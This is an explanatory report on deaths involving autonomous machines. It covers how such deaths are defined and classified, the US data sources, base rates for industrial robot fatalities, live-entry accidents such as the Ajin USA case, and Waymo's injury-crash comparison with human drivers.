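# Deaths involving autonomous machines: how often they happen, what causes them, and what they predict for AI agents

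## What counts as a death involving an autonomous machine

An autonomous machine is one that selects and carries out movements or actions for some period without a person directing each one. Factory robots, cars that steer themselves on highways, aircraft on autopilot and driverless mine trucks are all examples. People have died in accidents with such machines since at least 1979, when the United States recorded its first robot-related death. These deaths are also the closest thing to a track record for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, to complete a task.

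A count of these deaths depends on which machines qualify and how involved the machine must have been. US agencies define these differently, for different purposes, so their totals cannot simply be added together.

### Which machines qualify

Engineers take much of their vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the same definitions when its members compile robot statistics, so they also affect any death rate that uses IFR's robot counts as its denominator. The category has no sharp boundary because ISO treats autonomy as a matter of degree, graded by the quality of a machine's decision-making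 and its independence from people.

A table saw has power but no autonomy, because it repeats one motion while a person feeds it. Many factory robots also replay movements that a programmer taught them, but they count as autonomous because the program selects the next movement based on signals about the work, and one program can call up another with a different speed or position. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the manual for inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes this as a hazard in itself, because some movements happen so rarely that a nearby worker does not expect them.

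A person directs each movement of a remote-controlled machine from a distance, so ISO classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. But a single machine can be under direct human control for part of a shift and operate autonomously for the rest. Mobile robots may have remote controls as well as autonomous operation, and a factory robot in manual mode moves at less than 250 millimeters per second as a programmer directs it from a handheld control. A death in manual mode involves a robot that was not operating autonomously at that moment, but a search of accident files for the word "robot" will still return it.

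Cars are usually classified by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International. *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, summarizes them in one page. At Level 0, the driver gets at most warnings and momentary emergency interventions. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, called partial driving automation, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless cars, the system needs no human driver within set limits, such as a particular service area. Level 5 would extend this to all roads and conditions.

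A car's automation level describes how the driver and the car divide the driving, not how well the car drives. NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible at Level 2. But a Level 2 car steers and brakes for long stretches without anyone directing each movement, so it counts as an autonomous machine while the system is on.

An AI agent has no body, so it qualifies as an autonomous machine through its actions. It can contribute to a death only through something else, such as equipment it controls or a person who acts on its output. That puts more steps between the software and the victim, and makes it harder to tell whether the agent caused the death or was only involved in it.

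### Involvement, cause and probable cause

A machine is involved in a death if it was at the scene. It caused the death, in the ordinary sense, if the person would probably have lived had the machine behaved differently. Accident lists mostly record involvement. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include a worker who died in February 2024 after a robot arm crushed the worker's chest, and an April 2023 entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

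NHTSA deliberately uses a broad definition of a crash, which it defends in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The definition covers a vehicle that hits something and also one that contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's collision by the way it steers, brakes or accelerates. The automation must have been on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA keeps the window that long to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system are in control. A driverless car waiting at a red light therefore enters the data if a speeding driver hits it from behind and someone goes to the hospital.

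Finding out whether a machine involved in a death also caused it takes an investigation. In US transportation, the main investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which calls its formal finding about why an accident happened the probable cause. Under its rules, the agency determines "one or more probable causes" and issues recommendations to prevent similar accidents (NTSB, 2022). NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how investigators gather records, wreckage data and interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events, and draft a report with a determination of cause, which an office director or the Board's members then adopt. The agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. Companies whose products or staff were involved can join as "parties" and provide technical experts. Other government agencies may help establish the facts but may not take part in determining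 the cause.

Under its rules, the NTSB does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame, so its finding of probable cause is not a legal verdict. This matters when the findings are used as data, because investigators who want to prevent the next accident have a reason to name conditions that a manufacturer or regulator could change, while a court might stop at a negligent driver. Still, the findings come with the evidence and reasoning behind them, which most accident records do not include.

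### Three kinds of cause

Investigators can know how a machine killed someone without knowing what went wrong. A robot arm that crushes someone may have malfunctioned, or it may have been making its normal movement. Most of the possibilities fall into three classes, each with a question to test for it, although investigators and researchers sometimes disagree about which class a death belongs in.

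- Component fault: a part, sensor, link or piece of code fails to do what its design says it should. Did a part depart from its design?
- Specification error: the system follows its design, and the design is wrong for the situation. Did the system follow a design that was wrong?
- Handoff failure: someone had the job of watching the machine or taking over from it, and did not or could not do so in time. Was it a person's job to step in?

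Software can fall under either of the first two headings, because a program can depart from its design, for example by freezing or miscalculating a distance, or it can correctly carry out a bad rule.

In a hypothetical accident, an automated cart is moving pallets through a warehouse. Its designers set the software to ignore anything lower than half a meter so that scraps of packaging wouldn't keep stopping it. A worker is lying in the aisle to reach a parcel under a rack, and the cart doesn't slow down. When it is three meters away, she sits up, and the cart detects her and brakes. Brakes in good condition would stop it in two meters, but these are worn and need four. A supervisor in the control room has a camera view of the aisle and a stop button, but is busy with a jam on another screen. The cart hits the worker and kills her.

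The answer to all three questions is yes. The worn brakes no longer performed as designed. The half-meter rule worked as written but was wrong for an aisle where people sometimes lie down. Pressing the button was the supervisor's job, which is enough to meet the handoff test whether the supervisor was careless or had too many screens to watch. Fixing any one of the three would have saved her. Good brakes would have stopped the cart in time, and a better rule or a prompt press of the button would have started the braking early enough even with worn brakes.

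An accident can have causes in all three classes, so anyone who tallies accidents by cause has to say whether they count such an accident once, under its main cause, or three times, once in each class. If they count it three times, the shares of the three classes will add up to more than 100 percent.

*AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Arnold and Toner, 2021), classifies failures differently, as failures of robustness, specification or assurance. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. The brief's assurance failures overlap with handoff failures, and its specification failures are a narrower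 version of specification errors.

Robustness failures have no single counterpart, as two of the brief's hypothetical cases show. In one, driverless taxis that brake for human faces begin stopping abruptly beside city buses because the buses carry ads showing a singer's face. This is a specification error, because no part has broken and the face detection works as its engineers built it. In the other, a windstorm disrupts sensors at a chemical plant, the control software keeps reporting that open vents are safe, and chlorine gas escapes. The disrupted sensors are a component fault, but the software's inability to detect bad readings also looks like a specification error.

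Live entry cases, in which a person works within reach of a machine that still has power and can start moving, fit the three classes poorly. In one OSHA example, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker.

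The sensor had just started working properly again, and nothing had broken. Nobody was responsible for taking over from the robot. The design was arguably wrong, since a sensor signal alone could restart the robot next to a person, and OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding among the possible causes. But it also lists servicing during automatic operation and a failure to consider lockout, which means cutting a machine's power and physically preventing anyone from restoring it while someone works on it. Those are faults in how people organized the work around the machine, although lockout is not always possible, because programming and some troubleshooting require a worker to be within the robot's reach with the power on. If live entry counted as a specification error whenever a better fence or interlock could have prevented it, that class would include nearly every robot injury. It makes more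 sense to record live entry separately and then ask the three questions as well.

### What the records hold and what they leave out

No US record lists the deaths that autonomous machines caused. The closest for workplaces is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, which has run since 1992 and draws on sources such as death certificates, workers' compensation reports and news stories. It covers employees, the self-employed and volunteers. A death counts if a work injury contributed to it in any way, and the files record the object that produced the injury. That object can be a robot even if nothing was wrong with it. The census leaves out illnesses, deaths on a normal commute, and anyone who was not at work, such as a pedestrian out for a walk.

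*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* counts 41 deaths, found through a keyword search of restricted census files. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by staff at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes similar searches of Washington State's injury data and says that a standard classification for robot-related injuries would help. A keyword search could miss a narrative that mentions only a "machine" or an "arm".

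OSHA's severe-injury reports cover survivors. Employers under federal OSHA must report a work-related amputation, inpatient hospitalization or loss of an eye within 24 hours, and OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* counts 70,206 such reports from 2015 to 2021. The reports cover only about half of US workers, because they mostly exclude private employers in states that run their own safety programs, and OSHA considers the totals significantly underreported. Each report includes a short narrative, which makes the collection useful for learning what people were doing when a robot hurt them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* relies on those narratives and calls for more structured and detailed ones.

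NTSB investigations are the richest source on what causes these deaths, but a poor source on how often they happen. The agency investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, but only about 60 accidents in rail, highway, marine and pipeline transportation combined. According to NTSB's *Office of Highway Safety*, the office chooses road crashes for their national safety significance, their death toll or the interest they generate, and it investigates some crashes that involve new technology such as automated vehicles. NTSB highway reports are therefore a selection of notable crashes. The agency does not investigate factory accidents.

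NHTSA has required crash reports from named manufacturers and operators since 2021. For Level 2 systems, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to the hospital, set off an air bag or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, it also covers crashes that lead to a vehicle being towed or cause certain property damage. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports on Level 2 cars and 5,400 on more automated ones each year. Initial reports can rest on unverified allegations because the agency wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh. Several reports may describe the same crash.

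These data have two main gaps. First, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate a rate. NHTSA calls the reporting system an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparison. Second, some companies detect more of their crashes than others. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars do not transmit crash data may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on. A company with better data links can look more dangerous because it learns of more of its crashes.

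Mines have their own regulators, and in the United States they report to the Mine Safety and Health Administration instead of OSHA. Mine regulators' incident summaries can explain in some detail how a truck or loader hurt someone, but they don't give the hours that automated machines ran across the industry. Records of these deaths generally have this gap, which makes it hard to calculate a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened per unit of exposure in a defined group of past cases. Exposure is the amount of use over which the deaths are counted, such as robot-years, miles or flights. It nearly always has to come from a different source than the deaths, and that source may define the machines differently.

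## Deaths from industrial robots: how many, at what rate and during what work

Industrial robots are a good starting point for base rates because the United States has at least rough counts of both the deaths and the machines. Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, counted the deaths in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*. The number of machines comes from robot industry statistics, with estimates filling the gaps.

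### The count

The federal census of workplace deaths had no code solely for robots. Surgical robots, for instance, shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. Layne therefore searched the short written descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot" (a robot that works alongside people), "autonomous", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton". He also searched for "lifting arm" together with the names of a few machines that robots often serve, such as palletizers and die-casting machines.

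He then read every search result to check that a robot had played a part in the accident. He would count a worker who fell from a height while repairing a robot, or one whom a robot arm knocked into a second machine, even if the second machine caused the death. He would not count a robot operator who died in some unrelated way.

This left 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them (83 percent) and mobile robots in seven. In 32 deaths (78 percent), the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. Manufacturing accounted for 32 deaths, 12 of them at makers of vehicles and other transportation equipment. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the US car industry is located, had six deaths each.

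Layne thinks 41 deaths is probably an undercount. Some descriptions had too little detail to confirm that a robot was involved, and his search terms left out words such as "manipulator" and "effector" that might have found more cases.

An earlier NIOSH count was 20 deaths higher, though it covered two fewer years. When NIOSH (2017) announced its new robotics research center, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The announcement gives no method, but *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that the 61 deaths came from the same census. If so, the counts probably differ because the researchers accepted different cases.

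A later study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), shows how much that choice can matter. A keyword search of injury claims found 2,399 candidates, but when three reviewers read each one, they found that only 1,076 (45 percent) involved a robot. The keywords were broader than Layne's, so the same share may not apply to deaths. Still, reading the search results a little more loosely, or defining "robot" a little more widely, would be enough to raise the count of deaths from 41 to 61.

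### From a count to a rate

Forty-one deaths in 26 years is an average of 1.6 a year. Machines of all kinds killed about 770 US workers a year between 1992 and 2010, roughly 500 times as many, according to LexisNexis (2015), which summarizes a study of the same census.

A count this small depends partly on chance. If those 26 years were repeated with the same dangers, the number of deaths would probably be different, because each death depends on somebody being near a hazard at the wrong moment. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Using the observed 41 deaths as the expected count gives a standard deviation of 6.4, and a range of about two standard deviations either way gives a rough 95 percent interval of 28 to 54 deaths.

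The exact interval is slightly different because the Poisson distribution is lopsided. Its lower end is 29.4, the expected count at which 41 or more deaths would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is 55.6, the expected count at which 41 or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. That is about 29 to 56 deaths, or 1.1 to 2.1 a year. The interval accounts only for chance, not for missed cases or disputed definitions. NIOSH's earlier count of 61 lies outside it.

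A death rate also needs a measure of exposure, here robot-years, where one robot-year is one robot in use for one year. IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) reports that the United States had 393,700 industrial robots in 2024. For the middle of Layne's period, the best starting point is a world estimate from UNECE, the United Nations commission that then compiled robot statistics with IFR. UNECE estimated that there were at least 848,000 industrial robots worldwide at the end of 2004, just under half of them in Japan. North America had about a third as many as Japan, so 130,000 is a reasonable estimate for the United States.

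The figure of 50,000 for the start of 1992 is a guess, but an error of 20,000 in either direction would change the total exposure by only about 3 percent. Straight lines between these points give the following estimates.

| Period | Deaths | Average US robot stock | Robot-years | Deaths per million robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2004 | 19 | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 16 |
| 2005–2017 | 22 | 215,000 | 2.8 million | 8 |
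| Whole period | 41 | 150,000 | 4.0 million | 10 |

The overall rate is about 10 deaths per million robot-years, with a Poisson interval of 7 to 14. At that rate, a plant with 100 robots would average one death every 1,000 years.

Other reasonable choices move the figure:

- IFR's definition of an industrial robot covers manipulators with three or more axes, which leaves out driverless forklifts. Dropping the seven deaths with mobile robots, so that the deaths and the machines match better, lowers the rate to about 9.
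- UNECE's lower figure assumes that a robot lasts 12 years. If robots last 15, as a pilot study suggested, the stock was about a third larger and the rate is about 8.
- Using NIOSH's 61 deaths through 2015 raises the rate to about 18.

The third choice raises the rate above the Poisson interval, so for these deaths what is counted matters at least as much as chance.

Deaths per robot fell by about half between the first and second halves of the period. Deaths rose only from 19 to 22, while the average number of robots more than doubled. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because if the rate had stayed constant, the first half would have had about 12 of the 41 deaths on average, with less than a 2 percent chance of 19 or more. Better record-keeping is also unlikely to explain it. The census allowed longer descriptions from 2011 on, which should have made later deaths easier to find and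 so made the decline look smaller than it was.

Suresh and colleagues found that yearly claims for robot-related injuries in Ohio also fell, by 51 percent between 2001 and 2020, and that claims for injuries that kept people off work for eight or more days fell by 61 percent.

The reason for the decline is less clear. Safety standards improved over these years. The main US standard for industrial robots gained a structured hazard assessment in 1999 and aligned with the international standard in 2012. But part of the decline may come from measuring exposure in robot-years. If a company puts six robots in a fenced area that used to hold three, it doubles the robot-years for that area, but workers may not go inside any more often. A rate per entry would measure the danger better, but the national statistics do not record entries.

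### What the workers were doing

At least 24 of the 41 workers died during maintenance on the robot. The kind of maintenance was recorded for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those 17 it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks interrupt production briefly, and workers may do several in a shift.

Layne treats these numbers as minimums because a description that doesn't mention maintenance may be incomplete. Incomplete descriptions also make it hard to see a trend. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 earlier deaths and 16 of the 22 later ones. It may have become a bigger part of the problem, or the later descriptions may just be fuller, since the share that named the type of robot also rose, from 53 to 91 percent.

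Even if maintenance accounts for only the minimum of 59 percent of the deaths, it is far more deadly per hour than ordinary running, because a production robot spends most of its time producing. If maintenance took up 5 percent of a robot's hours, for example, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of ordinary running. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but any small share leads to a similar conclusion. A robot swinging a car door around an enclosure endangers people only when they go inside.

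Studies of injuries from the early years of robotics found a similar but less lopsided pattern. Of 36 accidents that injured Swedish workers, 15 happened during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal operation, according to *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986). The review also cites a Japanese series of 18 accidents in which unauthorized entry into the robot's range was an important factor.

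### How live entry kills

In a typical live entry death, the robot stands in a fenced enclosure called a cell and is programmed to make each movement only after receiving certain signals, such as a sensor's confirmation that a part is in place. When a part jams or dirt covers a sensor, the signal doesn't come and the robot stops. It still has power and will move when the signal arrives, but it looks switched off to someone outside the cell.

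A worker then goes in without locking out the power and pulls the jammed part free or wipes the sensor. This gives the robot the signal it was waiting for, so it makes its next movement while the worker is still in the way.

A death at a Washington State water bottling plant in December 2015 followed this sequence closely. The plant used driverless forklifts that steered by laser and stopped when a sensor detected something in their path. An alarm then sounded until a worker removed the obstacle, which was often a strip of plastic that had torn off a pallet's wrapping and stuck to the forks.

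The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything, after which someone had to reset the forklift by hand. Without the emergency stop, the forklift resumed work as soon as its path was clear. Investigators believe that the victim, a 45-year-old dock coordinator, reached under the raised forks for a strip of plastic without pressing the stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forks came down on him. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) concludes that he was probably kneeling or bending outside the area the sensor covered.

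The sensor, the forklift and the restart rule all seem to have worked as designed. The vehicle had warning signs against standing under the forks.

Cutting the power to only part of a system can be just as dangerous. Nebraska FACE's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) describes a case at a meat packing plant in which a mechanic had shut off the conveyor he was repairing, but nobody had locked out the rest of the system. A 23-year-old operator apparently stepped onto the conveyor to get a better view of the repair. His foot tripped a light sensor that still had power, and a computer-controlled platform came down on his head.

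The best-documented case is the death of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, at the Ajin USA car parts plant in Alabama in June 2016. A security camera recorded the 70 minutes around it, and the case led to a criminal conviction and a trial before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations.

The judge's decision in OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* describes how workers were supposed to enter the robot cells. Dust from welding settled on the sensors, so employees routinely had to go in and wipe them. Ajin's seven-step written procedure, which included photographs, required workers to put the robots on hold, switch them to manual mode and open a gate whose interlock disabled the robots. Each person going in then had to hang a personal lock on the gate, even if others had already hung theirs,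 so that nobody could close it and restore power while anyone was still inside.

On the day of the accident, a sensor fault stopped one of the machines. Several employees, including two supervisors, went into the cell to look at it, and none of them hung a lock to keep the machines from starting. Elsea followed about a minute after the first of them. She was a foot and a half from her supervisor when a robot started up and crushed her against another machine. She died the next day. Employees could clear some of the plant's sensors from the front of a cell, where a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the robot when something breaks them) protected them. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear couldn't be reached from the front, and no light curtain guarded it.

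Workers at the plant often skipped lockout. In the 15 minutes before the accident, they entered cells without it at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing, according to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Ajin's managers had received written warnings about the habit in 2014, in 2015 and again six weeks before the death. An OSHA inspector had toured the plant that March and had not seen anyone skip the procedure, so such a visit could easily miss the problem. Ajin pleaded guilty to a willful safety violation and admitted that proper lockout would have saved Elsea's life. The court ordered the company to pay a $500,000 fine, the maximum the law allowed, and $1 million to her estate.

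A person can also send the restart signal. In December 2024, an 18-year-old walked into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. A coworker at the control panel didn't know he was inside and reset the machine. The safety consultancy SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* faults the reliance on the door interlock, which protects only while the door stays open. A personal lock would have prevented the restart because the coworker could not have removed it. Driverless trucks in mines have similarly moved as workers boarded them.

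A worker can also start the robot that kills him. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a 1994 death in which a worker apparently started the robot with the controls he was holding while he bent over a wheel to check some settings.

### A failed handoff, a missing guard or both

Live entry deaths resemble handoff failures, because a person steps in after a machine stops. They also resemble guarding failures, because the person was able to reach a machine that could still move. Which kind of failure a case is depends on whether anyone had the job of taking over from the machine.

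At the bottling plant, the forklift stopped, sounded an alarm and stayed where it was until a worker cleared the path. The worker should have used the emergency stop first but didn't, so this was a handoff failure. How the forklift restarted was at least as important. After an emergency stop, it could move again only when a person allowed it. Without one, it could move as soon as its sensor field was empty, and that field did not cover the area under the forks. If the designers had required a manual reset after every stop, skipping the emergency stop would not have harmed the worker. The accident was therefore also a specification error, which better guarding would have fixed.

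A 2001 death in Michigan resulted from a guarding failure and involved no handoff of control from machine to person. According to MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a 29-year-old had clocked out and gone back to a plastic molding machine, apparently to look for tools he had borrowed. The machine was running normally, on a cycle of about 50 seconds. He climbed onto a guard about 15 feet above the floor and put his head between the robot and its frame, and the robot struck him on its way to collect the next part.

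The molding machine had a gate with three safety devices. The robot had been added six to eight months earlier, and the company had not assessed its risks or fenced off the space it moved through. The company relied on telling employees to keep out. The man's lockout training did not cover hazards specific to the robot. Michigan's safety agency issued no citations, and the standard that called for a barrier was voluntary.

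Elsea's death fits both descriptions. People take control of a robot cell by locking it out, and nobody did. But to protect workers at that sensor, the plant relied on every person remembering to apply a lock every time they entered. Dust made entries routine, and supervisors skipped the lock themselves. A light curtain or scanner that kept the robots from starting while anyone was inside would not have depended on people remembering the lock.

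Fences don't prevent all of these deaths. In the 1984 death that Sanderson and colleagues investigated, a die-casting operator got past a safety rail that had gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends. He may have been cleaning scrap off the floor with an air hose. The robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to stop the arm if it ever moved erratically. The robot stalled against his chest and kept pushing. A coworker found him after wondering why the air hose had been hissing for 10 to 15 minutes.

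The investigators thought the worker's behavior might have been the major factor, since he had finished a week of training three weeks earlier and coworkers had warned him about going in. Yet most of their design advice concerns the equipment: full fencing, no safety poles, and software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. CDC (1985) noted that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry. This is a general weakness of barriers, because the people who die are often experienced workers who go in on purpose to fix something. Sanderson and colleagues found the same in four earlier deaths in Japan. In all five cases, the robot came from behind and pushed the worker against other equipment.

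The most sensible way to classify these deaths is to record live entry first, as a guarding failure, and to add a handoff failure only where the machine had stopped and needed someone to intervene. Under that rule, the jams and sensor faults in Layne's data would mostly be both handoff and guarding failures, while the Michigan death would be a guarding failure alone. Layne's recommendations cover both kinds of failure: keeping the cell guarded, and shutting down and locking out all power before any nonroutine work.

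### Injuries, recent deaths and newer robots

There are too few deaths to learn much from them about newer types of robot, so researchers also study injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* identifies 77 robot-related accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. These are injuries and should not be added to the deaths.

Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, mostly broken legs and feet. Mobile robots account for 30 percent of these accidents but only 17 percent of the deaths Layne counted. This may be because mobile robots became more common in the later years, or because a robot that runs someone over at warehouse speed tends to break a foot rather than kill. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a sensor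 designed to detect a whole person will miss fingers.

OSHA's reports include 77 accidents in eight years, or fewer than 10 a year. Ohio alone averaged 54 robot-related compensation claims a year, about eight of which involved eight or more days off work. The thresholds and coverage differ, but the gap suggests that OSHA's reports cover a small part of the harm. Ohio had six deaths in Layne's 26 years, which gives a rough ratio of over 200 claims, most of them minor, for every death.

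For deaths after 2017, the main public source is OSHA's accident search. In May 2025, the 20 newest records under the keyword "robot" ran from January 2019 to February 2024, and OSHA marked nine of them as fatal. One of those deaths was from natural causes. The other eight, over about five years, work out to 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's average. The eight include workers crushed by a spot-welding robot in 2022 and caught in a robotic palletizer in 2021. Others are less clearly robot deaths, such as one involving a "wind-up machine", where the record's title doesn't mention a robot.

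If the US had an average of about 350,000 robots over those years, eight deaths is a rate of 4 to 5 per million robot-years, which would continue the decline. But with so few deaths, the Poisson interval runs from about 2 to 9 per million robot-years, and a keyword search of OSHA records is likely to miss some cases that the census would include.

Useful death figures for 2025 and 2026 are not yet available. In June 2026, the newest accident of any kind in OSHA's database was from March 2025. Meanwhile, US companies installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 percent, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Worldwide, IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in use and shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. About 117,000 of those service robots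 were for transport and logistics, and many such robots work in the same space as people instead of behind fences.

For a new type of robot, there may be no deaths to count, but a record without deaths still limits how high the death rate is likely to be. By the rule of three, if nobody has died in n units of exposure, the 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. This follows from the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing no deaths in n units is e^(−rn) when the true rate is r. That chance falls to about 5 percent when rn reaches 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no deaths would be less than 5 percent.

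The bound is often high. If a factory has run 200 robots for ten years without a death, those 2,000 robot-years are enough to rule out only rates above 1,500 deaths per million robot-years, about 150 times the US average. If 10,000 humanoid robots worked for a year and killed no one, the bound would be 300 per million, still 30 times the average for industrial robots. To show with 95 percent confidence that humanoids were no deadlier than that average, their makers would need about 300,000 robot-years without a death. A single death would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of robot-years, and the requirement to about 470,000 robot-years.

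The rule also works only if any death would have been noticed. The records have no standard code for robots, and OSHA's database lags by more than a year, so finding no deaths involving a new type of machine is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

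## Death rates of partly automated and driverless cars

Governments already estimate how many miles people drive, so death rates should be easier to calculate for cars than for robots. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless cars, publishes its mileage, so the calculation works fairly well for those cars. It doesn't work well for partly automated cars, because manufacturers don't have to publish how far their customers drive with the systems on.

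### The human baseline

US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, or one per 91 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026). The rate in 2024 was 1.19. NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

The half-year figure is the latest, but the 2025 full-year rate of 1.10 is a better basis for comparison because the rate tends to rise later in the year. In the first half of 2025 it was 1.05. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026, partly because the council counts deaths up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA counts only those within 30 days.

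Both figures count everyone killed, whether in a car, on a motorcycle or on foot. They also include deaths involving drunk drivers, old cars and unlit country roads, so they are only a rough standard for a new taxi that works in cities.

### Waymo's injury record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The company publishes percentages and differences, from which the approximate counts follow:

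| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance alone can't explain a gap this wide, even with a count of only three. The 95 percent Poisson interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which would still mean a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

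The "expected" column is harder to get right than the Waymo column. Kusano and colleagues published the latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo uses the same method for its newer figures.

The method starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's comparison covers, which excludes freeways. It then weights the human crash rate by where in each county Waymo's cars drive. Human crash rates vary widely by location, with an estimated 0.39 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles in Waymo's part of San Francisco and 0.10 in its part of Phoenix.

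The comparison also has to use the same definition of a crash for both sets of records. Waymo must report crashes that its cars may have contributed to without touching anything, while police records list only the vehicles that made contact. The comparison therefore leaves out Waymo's no-contact crashes, along with those in which its car was stationary in a parking space.

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to make up for this. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller, but still 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which air bags deploy or people are seriously injured.

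The last adjustment is to count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A driverless car that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles in crashes for both its own cars and human drivers. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the choice makes a large difference.

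Some differences remain. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data aren't detailed enough to adjust for time of day. Waymo's cities get little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark also includes impaired drivers, so a driver who is sober and paying attention would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

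### Which crashes the cars avoid

Kusano and colleagues sorted crashes into 11 types, which Waymo still uses. For injury crashes, the biggest difference is at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 collisions with other vehicles and Waymo had 15. The improvement is much smaller for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169. They make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of the expected human total. This makes sense because a cautious car can avoid running a red light but can't do much to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

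*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) addresses the same question without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types that all driverless operators report to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. If one type of crash falls faster than crashes overall, its share must shrink, so the mix can confirm a pattern like Waymo's. But it can't show whether there are fewer crashes, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

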